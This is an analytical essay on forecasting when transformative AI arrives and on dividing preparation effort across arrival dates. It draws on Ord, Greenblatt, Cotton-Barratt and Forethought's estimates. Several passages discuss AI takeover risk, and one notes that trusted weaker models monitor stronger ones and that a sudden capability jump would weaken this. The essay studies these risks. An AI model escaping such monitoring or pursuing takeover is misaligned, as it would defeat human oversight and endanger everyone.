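Todd attributes his own forecasting errors to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that when AI improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He thinks his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes in late 2025.

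Other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with year-end results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, they were somewhat low, expecting 60% when the result was 72.6%. Their only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, which they underestimated by 20 percentage points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at 352 AI scientists who forecast 32 milestones in 2016, and finds that by 2023 they had, on the whole, got the pace about right. *AI 2027* erred in the direction of overestimating progress, as events have moved more slowly than in its scenario.

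Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, although they underestimated how quickly it would pass tests and earn money. A computer can check the answers to most of the tests, and Ord would expect the fastest progress on tasks like these.

Longer forecasts have moved much more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had to make predictions and persuade one another. It ended a month before ChatGPT was released. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports forecasts of when an AI would be able to pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The median was 2060 for superforecasters (90% range 2035 to 2120) and 2046 for experts (2029 to 2097), though only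 a few dozen people answered this question. The superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

In surveys of AI researchers, the forecast date for human-level AI moved only from 2061 to about 2059 between 2016 and 2022, then came forward to 2047 a year later. Cotra's forecast moved from 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022. On Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period, according to a graph that Ord reproduces.

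### Wider, earlier or both?

A forecaster who has used all the available evidence should not expect to revise the forecast in a particular direction, because expecting to move to an earlier date next year is already a reason to move to one now.

Large revisions should also be rare. If a forecaster's probabilities are reliable, the chance that a 10% forecast will ever climb to 50% is at most one in five. Half of the events that reach 50% happen, so if more than a fifth of the events that started at 10% reached it, more than a tenth of them would happen. A single move from 10% to 50% is therefore unremarkable, but a forecaster who keeps making revisions that large has been overconfident.

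The fall in the Metaculus wait was larger still. A forecaster who began with a wait of 50 years would have expected about 45 to remain after five years, but the forecast by then was about 5, a ninefold drop. The superforecasters' range in the 2022 tournament corresponds to a log-spread of about 0.6, and at that spread a ninefold change is more than three and a half standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the Metaculus forecasters were answering a different question, but large, repeated revisions like this suggest that the earlier ranges were too narrow.

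The same language models surprised researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus users, so the record of their revisions contains closer to one or two independent errors than to a thousand.

The size of past revisions gives a rough idea of how wide a forecast should be now. Ord notes that AI researchers' expected wait became about 30% shorter between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If news changes the remaining wait by that much each year, in an unpredictable direction, the changes over six years add up to a log-spread of about 0.9. With a median of six years, the 80% interval would run from 2 to 18 years. That year was unusual because it included ChatGPT's release, and if yearly changes were 20% instead, the interval would be 3 to 12 years. Both intervals are wider than the concentrated forecast in the running example (log-spread 0.4) and narrower than the broad one (1.3).

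Whether a forecast should also move earlier depends on how it was made. Someone who still relies on the surveys of 2022 or 2023 should both widen the range and move it earlier. Someone who already extrapolates the faster trend since 2024 has made the correction Todd recommends, and moving the forecast earlier again would count the same evidence twice. For that forecaster, the record is mainly a reason to widen the range, with more room for an early surprise like the one the AI Futures Project had in November.

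Forecasters have less of a track record to rely on for politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents, and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. The essay's political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Nardo expects politics and the economy to influence AI development more over time, so the methods that worked for technical trends will cover less of what matters. This is most important for unconditional forecasts, which have to allow for the possibility of a treaty, a war over Taiwan or a public backlash.

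## How does the shape change what a project is worth?

People preparing for transformative AI often have to choose between quick projects and slow ones. A slow project may achieve more, but transformative AI could arrive before it produces results. The weight this risk deserves depends on the whole forecast, so two people with the same median arrival date can reach opposite decisions.

### The survival rule

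Suppose a project is worth *V* if it pays off before transformative AI arrives, and nothing otherwise. If its lead time (how long it takes to pay off) is *t* years, then

expected value = *V* × (survival probability at *t* years).

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord applies this rule to writing a book. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on the biggest risks to humanity, because he feared AGI was too close. There turned out to be time, but afterwards he thought it was too late to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, which includes planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, about a year for printing, and another year or so for readers to act on it. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would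 otherwise have. Since his median is 2038, even a project with a twelve-year lead time would keep about half.

A loss of 20% is small compared with the differences between projects. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that slow projects quite often have ten times the impact of the quick alternatives. One of his examples is AI governance. When Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field ten years ago, Ord had to ask him what the term meant. Governments around the world now seek advice from the field's researchers.

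The book would lose more of its value in the running example, where the median is six years away. The table shows the survival probability at four lead times. The last column uses the early-peak example from before.

| Lead time | Concentrated | Broad | Early peak, long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 99.7% | 80% | 77% |
| 5 years | 68% | 56% | 51% |
| 10 years | 10% | 35% | 46% |
| 20 years | 0.1% | 18% | 38% |

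Under the concentrated forecast, a ten-year project has to produce about ten times as much value as a two-year one to be equally worthwhile. Under the broad forecast it has to produce only about 2.3 times as much, and under the early-peak forecast 1.7 times. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next. His guess is plausible under the broad forecast, but under the concentrated one few ten-year projects would remain the best option.

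A five-year project, on the other hand, keeps more of its value under the concentrated forecast. The two survival curves cross at their shared median, so a forecaster who broadens a forecast without moving its median should place less value on projects shorter than the median and more on longer ones. Broadening the forecast also makes both one-year and ten-year projects more attractive relative to a three-year project.

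If a project slips by a year, it loses a share of its value equal to the chance of arrival in that year. Under the concentrated forecast, a project loses 0.3% of its value if it takes two years instead of one, but 26% if it takes six years instead of five. Under the broad forecast, the same delays reduce its value by 13% and 10%, so even an early delay loses a substantial share.

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence, which was about 15 months away at the time. It urges nontechnical people to choose work that can produce results within six to twelve months, such as persuading AI companies to pause. With that median and a log-spread of 0.4, a five-year project would have to be worth more than 2,000 times as much as a one-year project, if finished in time, to compete. With a log-spread of 1.3, it would have to be worth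 only four times as much, so an early median alone does not rule out slow projects.

Jurkovic's median is also conditional on nobody slowing AI down, but choosing a project requires an unconditional forecast. Jurkovic separately argues for urgency because the next year may offer the last chance to prevent a catastrophe. That argument is about leverage, so it can't be settled with survival probabilities.

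### Where the rule fails

Many projects produce their benefits gradually. In an example from the blog Multiplier, someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036, when its benefit would run out. If they plan around a median arrival date at the end of 2033, they get either seven years of work without the degree or five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which are equally valuable. If they use a whole distribution of arrival dates instead, the degree is slightly better.

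A project like this is worth the sum of its yearly payoffs, with the survival rule applied to each. In the running example, if the degree's benefit lasts for a thirty-year career, the degree reduces the expected total by 3% under the concentrated forecast but raises it by 14% under the broad one. The results differ because the broad forecast, despite having the same median, gives a higher chance of a long career before transformative AI.

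Other projects become more valuable the longer they have to grow. Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined. If a similar organisation recruits the same number of people each year, and each of them then does the same amount of good every year, its total impact grows with the square of the time available, so doubling the time quadruples the impact. If it stops after twenty years or when transformative AI arrives, whichever comes first, its expected impact is about 1.4 times what the six-year median alone suggests under the concentrated forecast, and 3.4 times under the broad one.

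Slow projects can also lose value before transformative AI arrives, because the world changes. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading AI companies may be different, China may have caught up on chips, and mass unemployment may have transformed the politics of AI. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is only about nine years old. A ten-year plan to win influence at one particular company could finish before transformative AI arrives and still be useless, so the survival probability overstates its value.

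The rule undervalues work that stays useful after transformative AI arrives. Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, says he knows of no organisation working out what people should do when there is no work left for them. If someone founded one, much of its work might matter most after AI had taken the jobs. Suppose a project keeps a fifth of its value when transformative AI arrives first. The multiple a ten-year project needs to match a two-year one then falls from about 10 to 3.6 under the concentrated forecast, and from 2.3 to 1.8 under the broad one.

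How much value remains depends on when people make the decisions that matter. Ryan Greenblatt expects many of them to come well after AI can automate AI research. According to *Multiplier*, he puts 15% of the importance of these decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These weights make the master's degree the better choice by a wider margin, but *Multiplier*'s final calculation also gives early work extra leverage, which makes the degree the worse choice. Greenblatt's percentages are rough, but they are a good reason not to treat transformative AI as a deadline for everything. Ord's deadline fits a project to prevent an AI takeover much better than it fits a project to decide how people should share the benefits of AI.

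### Expecting regret

Ord imagines that transformative AI arrives when he is three and a half years into a new book and the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel terrible, and he suspects people avoid slow projects partly because they anticipate this feeling. But he says no textbook on rationality recommends basing decisions on whether you might feel foolish.

Suppose a ten-year project would be worth four times as much as a two-year one if each were finished before transformative AI overtook it. Under the broad forecast, the ten-year project has a 65% chance of being overtaken, so whoever starts it will probably regret it. But its expected value is 4 × 0.35 = 1.4, compared with 0.8 for the two-year project, so someone who chose the two-year project to avoid regret would give up about 40% of the expected value. Under the concentrated forecast, the ten-year project has a 90% chance of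 being overtaken and an expected value of only 0.4, which makes it a bad bet. Regret is likely under both forecasts, so expecting it doesn't help someone decide whether to start the project.

People can also regret projects that they never started. This is harder to picture than an author's regret over an obsolete manuscript, because few people would know whom to blame for work that nobody did. Wiblin says that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's search for a safer way to build advanced AI will probably seem a little irrelevant if recursive self-improvement works next year. But Ord considers the possibility that governments will eventually be ready to delay superintelligence. They may be more willing to do so if researchers can offer a credible way to get the benefits safely later, and that research takes years, so it would have to start before governments asked for it.

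Someone who would have to spend their savings or delay having a family for a ten-year project may still reasonably turn it down, since its expected value to the world leaves out these sacrifices. Reluctance to start may also be a sign that the project would achieve less than its founder claims. These are reasons to revise the estimate of the project's benefits or the sacrifices it requires. But the survival probability already accounts for the chance of arriving too late, so subtracting more for the disappointment counts that chance twice.

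Backing a hundred slow projects protects a funder against the failure of any one team, but not against early transformative AI, which would arrive before any of the hundred produced results. The only protection against that is to back some projects that would produce results sooner.

### Why spread effort over several dates?

Planners should spread their effort across projects because returns diminish. The tenth team preparing for arrival in 2028 will usually add less than the first. If every hour of work were as productive as the last, putting all effort into the single best project would maximise expected value.

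Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes the probability of each arrival scenario from its leverage, which is the expected impact of a strategy if that scenario comes true. To divide effort among the scenarios, a planner needs to estimate both, as well as how quickly returns diminish.

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* explains why returns in a research field are often roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort adds about the same benefit. A field has many separate problems, some of which take a week of combined work and others a century. Suppose about as many problems take 10 to 100 days as take 100 to 1,000, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average. Solving the second group then takes ten times as much work and brings the same benefit. This result depends little on how well researchers choose their problems. In one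 of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, they know nothing about difficulty and work on all 100 problems at once. When total effort rises fivefold, the return on further effort falls to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth for an exact logarithm.

Let *p* be the probability of a scenario, *L* its leverage and *x* the share of effort that goes to it. With logarithmic returns, the planner wants to maximise the sum over all scenarios of

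*p* × *L* × ln(*x*).

A little extra effort in a scenario adds value at the rate *pL*/*x*, where *p* is the scenario's probability, *L* is its leverage, and *x* is its share of the effort. If this rate is higher for early arrival than for late arrival, the planner can do better by moving some effort from late to early. The best split makes the rate equal across scenarios, which means each scenario's share is proportional to its probability times its leverage.

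With equal leverage, the best share of effort for each period is its probability. The table divides the running example into arrival before year 3, in years 3 to 10, and later. It also includes a planner who prepares almost exclusively for the window around the median, and another who averages the two forecasts. (The median planner keeps 5% for each of the other periods because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which is too harsh a penalty for leaving out a period.) The last two columns show how much effort each split wastes. If a split wastes 50%, the best split would achieve the same expected value with half the effort.

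| Split | Before year 3 | Years 3 to 10 | After year 10 | Waste if the concentrated forecast is right | Waste if the broad forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the concentrated forecast | 4% | 86% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Best for the broad forecast | 30% | 36% | 35% | 42% | 0% |
| Median planner | 5% | 90% | 5% | 2% | 58% |
| Average of the two forecasts | 17% | 61% | 22% | 15% | 12% |

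Someone who acts on the concentrated forecast when the broad one is right wastes about half of their effort, and the opposite mistake wastes 42%. A planner who can't decide between the forecasts can average them, which wastes no more than 15% whichever one is right.

The median planner, who prepares only for the years around the median, does worst of all under the broad forecast. Those years contain only 36% of the probability. The median falls there because large amounts of probability lie on either side, and the planner prepares for neither side. Under the concentrated forecast, the years around the median contain 86% of the probability, so preparing for them alone is nearly the best plan.

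These shares depend on how fast returns diminish. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but used a curve with more slowly diminishing returns for GiveWell, which recommends charities. On that curve, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.375, rather than to spending itself. The best shares are proportional to the product of probability and leverage, raised to the power 1/0.375, or about 2.7. The concentrated forecaster should put more than 99% of effort into years 3 to 10, but the broad forecaster's shares hardly change, at 24%, 39% and 37%.

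The case for spreading effort is therefore more robust under the broad forecast, where it doesn't depend on getting the curve exactly right. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt still leans towards the logarithmic model for research breakthroughs, but says the slower curve may suit research funding because there may be many mediocre projects to fund. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the logarithmic model can fail when a field is new. Some preparations for late arrival are still at that stage.

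The calculation also treats work for one scenario as useless in the others, but real projects often help in more than one. Forethought notes that research aimed at early arrival builds a community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. This overlap reduces the loss from dividing effort badly between scenarios. The shares describe everyone's effort combined, so an individual can still specialise in one period.

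A planner can also put off some of the preparation for late arrival until it is clear that AI has not arrived early, but some of it cannot wait. Forethought's examples of slow strategies include outreach to high-school students and support for candidates for state office, who may later win more powerful positions. If transformative AI arrives in 2038, a candidate who first wins a state seat in 2028 has ten years to rise. If supporters wait until 2035, their candidate has three.

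## Should early arrival get more effort than its probability alone would give it?

The portfolio rule matches effort to probability only when leverage, the good done by an hour of work, is the same whenever AI arrives. Many people who work on AI safety think leverage is higher if AI arrives early, so they would give early arrival a larger share of effort than its probability. How much larger depends on their goals and the shape of their forecast.

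### The case for extra weight

Ryan Greenblatt made this case in March 2026, in a reply to Ord's essay. He accepted that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should focus on early arrival anyway.

One of his reasons is neglect. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, only the people working on the problem by then will have had a chance to prepare for it. If it arrives in 2040, many others will have joined them, probably including heads of government, so any one person's contribution will matter less.

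With logarithmic returns, a planner can calculate how large this effect might be. Let *p* be the probability of arrival within three years. Let *F* be the amount of work people will do on late arrival after those three years, as a multiple of all the work they do during them. The best share of the next three years' work to spend on early arrival is then

*p* × (1 + *F*),

up to a maximum of 100%. If *F* is 1, the share is 8% under the concentrated forecast in the running example and 59% under the broad one. If *F* is 2, the shares are 12% and 89%. People in the 2030s can make up for a slow start on late arrival, but they can't go back and prepare for 2028.

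The formula is valid only if preparation for late arrival can wait, and some of it can't. Neglect may also not fall steadily with time. One contributor to *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, an older LessWrong discussion, expected the problem to be most neglected if AI came soon or very late. The same contributor gave a further reason to discount long-term preparations, which is that a war or another catastrophe could ruin them before AI arrived.

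Greenblatt also expects early arrival to be riskier, and thinks most work does more good where the risk is higher. The second claim can hold only up to a point. Suppose a piece of work improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe by 10%. It would cut a 5% risk by 0.4 percentage points and a 50% risk by 2.4 points, but it would cut a 95% risk by only 0.5 points, because the work is too small to make much difference when catastrophe is nearly certain.

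*What timelines to act on* (Delaney, 2026) explains that people who disagree about the overall danger can therefore draw opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, and should concentrate on that. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain may expect most good outcomes to come from late arrival, and could do more good by improving the chances that late arrival goes well.

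Early arrival is also easier to plan for. Planners know which companies are likely to build the AI, roughly how they will build it and who will be in government. Greenblatt adds that people tend to think more practically about things that are near. *Timelines to what?*, the Multiplier post about the master's degree, notes that ease of planning matters more for some investments than for others. Researchers preparing for late arrival have to guess what AI development will look like by then, but a degree is useful in many possible futures.

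Greenblatt's remaining argument is that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival transfers less well to early arrival. Suppose an early project keeps 60% of its value if AI comes late, and a late project keeps 20% if AI comes early. If the projects are otherwise equally good, the early one is the better choice whenever the chance of early arrival exceeds one in three. If both transferred equally well, the threshold would be one in two. The chance of arrival within three years is 30% under the broad forecast, just below the one-in-three threshold, and 4% under the concentrated forecast, far below it.

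Delaney similarly argues that people who prepared for early arrival will have time to change plans if AI takes longer, while those who prepared for late arrival may have no time to change if it comes early. Some work, such as building a community, is an exception because nobody can rush it at the end.

The transfer argument partly conflicts with the argument from neglect. If AI arrives late, work that transfers will join a large body of other people's work, so by Greenblatt's own reasoning it should add less. Some long-term work may also transfer to early arrival better than he expects. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can start slow research now and let AI agents continue it within a few years. If that works, a ten-year research programme might produce results in three or four years, although researchers who planned to hand it over would start with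 somewhat different problems.

Greenblatt says that people who focus on early arrival should consider whether their work could do harm if AI comes late, but he doesn't think this is usually a big problem. One reader doubted this, because AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify racing to the frontier so that they can make AI safe once they get there. Forecasters could also lose credibility if their warnings of early arrival prove wrong, as Ord fears.

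### A model from 2015

The argument from neglect is older than today's early forecasts. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared safety work for AI that arrives "soon", within two decades, with work for AI that arrives "later", in the five or so decades after that. Almost everyone at the time thought later arrival was much more likely, but Cotton-Barratt argued that work aimed at early arrival might still be worth more.

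The first version of the model covers the direct value of the work. Nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, so Cotton-Barratt assumed logarithmic returns, which make the value of extra work inversely proportional to the total that people will eventually do. The value of work on soon arrival, divided by the value of work on later arrival, is

(*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ).

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total resources that would go into preparing for it before AI arrived. The subscripts stand for soon and later. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford estimated each ratio, and one more for the second version of the model.

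| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total resources by arrival, later to soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as later arrival, but extra work on it was worth about three times as much, mainly because far fewer resources would go into it.

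The second version accounts for work attracting more work. A researcher may train two students, who train others. If the total work on a problem grows exponentially like this, someone who adds 1% to it today also makes it 1% larger at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that extra 1% brings the same benefit whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2070, so early arrival loses the advantage of being more neglected. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, because a unit of work is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The medians now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on later arrival about one and a half times as valuable.

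Growth can cancel the advantage of neglect. If the field grows by 20% a year, the total work will be 6.2 times as large after ten years, and each hour will add only 1/6.2 as much. But if the effect of recruitment also grows by 20% a year, an hour spent recruiting today will produce 6.2 hours of work by then, which together add as much as one hour of direct work now. The argument from neglect therefore applies best to work that doesn't multiply, such as testing a particular model for dangerous behaviour, and least to building movements and research fields.

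Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two versions, and concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. The estimates were too uncertain to support a much stronger conclusion. Taking the lowest figure for each ratio in the first version gives 0.12, and the highest gives 153. Even so, Cotton-Barratt leaned towards more work on early arrival.

Forecasts have changed a lot since then. If the other ratios were unchanged, a forecaster who now gave equal odds to arrival before and after 2035 would get a ratio of 15 in favour of early arrival from the first version and 3 from the second. But those ratios have probably changed, because much of the work done since 2015 would be useful if AI arrived before 2035. That work makes early arrival less neglected and reduces the lead that later arrival had in work already done.

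### What is the future worth if AI comes early?

Cotton-Barratt's model treats averting a catastrophe as equally valuable at any date. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill drop that assumption in a January 2026 Forethought note. Preventing an AI takeover matters more if the future that follows is good, and how good it is may depend on when AI arrives.

Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways to improve the long-term future. *Takeover impact* comes from making an AI takeover less likely. It equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. *Trajectory impact* comes from making that future better, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. It equals the increase in that future's value multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

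*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the note, defines the value scale in a footnote as running from 0 for a future after an AI takeover to 1 for the best achievable future. Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover and the future would then be worth 0.2. Cutting the takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to the expected value. Raising that future's value by 0.01 adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008.

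The two authors each estimated how valuable the future would be without a takeover if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. To simplify, they assumed that almost all the expected value lies in futures close to the best achievable one, then multiplied the probabilities of clearing four obstacles.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
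|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power start with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who disagree | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
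| **Value of the future** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Both authors put the highest value on AI arriving in 2035. They think early arrival is worse partly because AI would probably improve very suddenly, leaving institutions little time to respond and making it easier for one company or government to seize control. If AI arrives in 2045, progress is likely to be slower and the world better informed, but China is much more likely to be in the lead, and both authors think extreme concentration of power would be more likely then.

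In Taylor's estimates, which of these two dangers is larger depends on when AI arrives. If it arrives in 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of overwhelming dominance and, given that dominance, a 22% chance of a coup, which together contribute about 19 percentage points of risk. China contributes another 5. If AI arrives in 2045, the American contribution falls to about 2 points, but the Chinese one rises to 25. The combined risk is lowest if AI arrives in 2035.

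Dividing the values gives a test for people who want to reduce takeover risk. For Taylor, the future is worth 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027, and for MacAskill the ratio is 0.068/0.044 = 1.54. Early arrival wins only if effort there cuts takeover risk by 29% to 54% more than the same effort would for arrival in 2035. For example, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035 should prefer 2027 only if they could cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points there. To prefer 2045 to 2035, they would have to cut the risk by 58% to 93% more. (The upper figure should be about 75%, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14.)

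Multiplying only the first two rows of the table would make 2035 just 4% to 6% better than 2027. Most of the difference between the two dates comes from people's values and how well they reflect on them, which are the hardest things in the table to estimate. Taylor calls the numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about reflection. Someone who has no view about how these two factors vary with the date should use a much lower threshold than 29%.

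### Who should aim early?

Whether people pass Forethought's test depends on what they can offer. Taylor and MacAskill say that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably do. If AI arrives soon, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and there will be no time to train newcomers. The current safety community also has close connections with the leading AI companies. It could lose these connections if governments took over AI development or China took the lead.

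Money has less leverage if advanced AI arrives in 2027, because a funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before then. By 2035 there may be more organisations to support, and if AI is improving more slowly, funders may have a long period in which to pay AI workers to do safety research. The note therefore advises funders to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035.

For people trying to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios where AI arrives late, perhaps in 2045. They reason that a takeover is less likely if society has had more time to prepare and AI improves more slowly. The main safeguards use weaker, trusted AI models to monitor stronger ones, and a sudden jump in ability would make the weaker models less useful for this. But Taylor and MacAskill think early AI might be safer in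 one way, because today's models gain a good understanding of human values from human writing, and a later kind of AI might lack it.

Greenblatt is most sympathetic to this last part of the reply. In March he named two claims that could change his mind about focusing on early arrival. One is that a large share of all work should go to improving the future in ways other than preventing takeover, and the other is that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He believed neither but was very uncertain about both. So part of the disagreement is about what people should be trying to achieve, which forecasts can't settle.

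Taylor and MacAskill warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the highest value on early arrival. They first expected late arrival to lead to better futures, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds when they considered China's growing influence. They consider the method more important than the estimates.

When they wrote in January 2026, there were 23 months left until the end of 2027, and there are now about 13. The problem is even more neglected in a future where AI arrives that soon, but a project that needs 18 months would now finish too late to make a difference there. A researcher who passed the test in January should check again whether their work would finish in time.

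### How much difference does leverage make?

Under the portfolio rule, doubling the leverage of arrival before year 3 raises that period's best share of effort from 4% to 8% for the concentrated forecaster in the running example and from 30% to 46% for the broad one. If the period has probability *p* and *k* times the leverage of the others, its share is

*kp* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*).

The table gives the best shares for several values of *k* and shows how much effort a planner wastes if they allocate it based on probability alone.

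| Leverage before year 3, relative to later | Best early share, concentrated | Best early share, broad | Waste from ignoring it, concentrated | Waste from ignoring it, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 times | 8% | 46% | 1% | 6% |
| 3 times | 12% | 56% | 5% | 14% |
| 10 times | 30% | 81% | 31% | 43% |

To justify half of all effort, early arrival would need 23 times the leverage of later arrival under the concentrated forecast, but only 2.4 times under the broad one. Two people who agree about leverage and the median can therefore still disagree about whether to focus on early arrival.

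Even a broad forecaster doesn't need a precise estimate of leverage. Missing a twofold difference in leverage wastes only 6% of effort, much less than the 50% wasted by planning with the concentrated forecast when the broad one is right. Leverage matters more if returns diminish slowly. With the flatter returns curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell, doubling leverage raises the share of effort a broad forecaster gives to early arrival from 24% to 67%, though the concentrated forecaster's share stays below 1%.

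Forethought's estimates reduce these shares somewhat. Suppose a researcher can cut takeover risk by twice as much if AI arrives early, but the future is then worth less, as Taylor and MacAskill think. If we treat all later arrival like arrival in 2035, the researcher has 1.3 to 1.6 times as much leverage with early arrival as with later arrival. The broad forecaster's best share of effort for early arrival then falls from 46% to between 35% and 40%.

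*Timelines to what?* applies larger multipliers to Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will be made. It triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third.

| Period | Greenblatt's importance of decisions | After multipliers of 3 and 1/3 | After multipliers of 1.5 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 24% |
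| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

The milder multipliers in the last column give a nearly even split across the four periods, so the emphasis on the years before 2029 comes almost entirely from the leverage estimates. Those estimates have a weak basis. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and the post says they may be totally wrong.

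Delaney proposes a simpler adjustment, planning around the 30th percentile of a forecast instead of the median. In the running example, this moves the planning date from six years away to 4.9 under the concentrated forecast and 3.0 under the broad one. The rule rightly gives the broad forecaster a larger correction, but it still leaves them with a single date. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and also thinks people should specialise, even if they all share the same forecast. Staff at AI companies and in important government jobs are best placed to prepare for very early arrival, and high-school students for late arrival.

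### Does early arrival already get enough?

Even if early arrival deserves extra effort, it may already be getting it. In January 2026 Ord suggested this as a topic for an online debate in the effective altruism movement. Commenting on a thread by Tremlett (2026), *Propose a debate topic*, he described the movement's present emphasis on early arrival as "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet".

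One reader replied that the movement's median forecast was about right, and that only certain people and organisations had gone to extremes. Ord answered that people with a correct median may still do too little for the half of cases in which AI arrives after the median date. He limited the criticism to effective altruists and perhaps AI safety specialists. He thought most citizens and politicians give late arrival enough weight.

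Ord accepts much of the case for giving early arrival extra weight. According to 80000_Hours, he agrees that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society will be least prepared. He objects to advising everyone to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He also says he isn't sure how the specialists divide their time, since he mostly sees public appeals for urgent work.

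A commenter on Ord's essay doubted that specialists are hedging well against early arrival. The commenter thought too much effort goes into solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, and too little into slowing AI down. The sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time. The commenter had also seen almost no research on how to solve AI's other problems if AI came early, and thought the best answer was to pause AI development.

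Ord and the commenter could both be right. A researcher may talk constantly about 2028 while working on a problem that will take until 2035. Early arrival therefore looks crowded if we count researchers by what they say, but neglected if we count them by when their work will be useful. One reason for neglecting work that would be useful early, which Cotton-Barratt noted in 2015, is that people hate to look silly. If someone prepares for an event with a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the effort will probably look like a waste, however sensible it was.

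*Timelines to what?* takes a middle position, suggesting that the field's current division of effort is probably not far from the paper's leverage-weighted one. Delaney thinks it would be interesting to analyse how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each arrival date. A useful count would sort projects by when they are due to produce results and whether those results would still matter if AI arrived sooner or later than expected.

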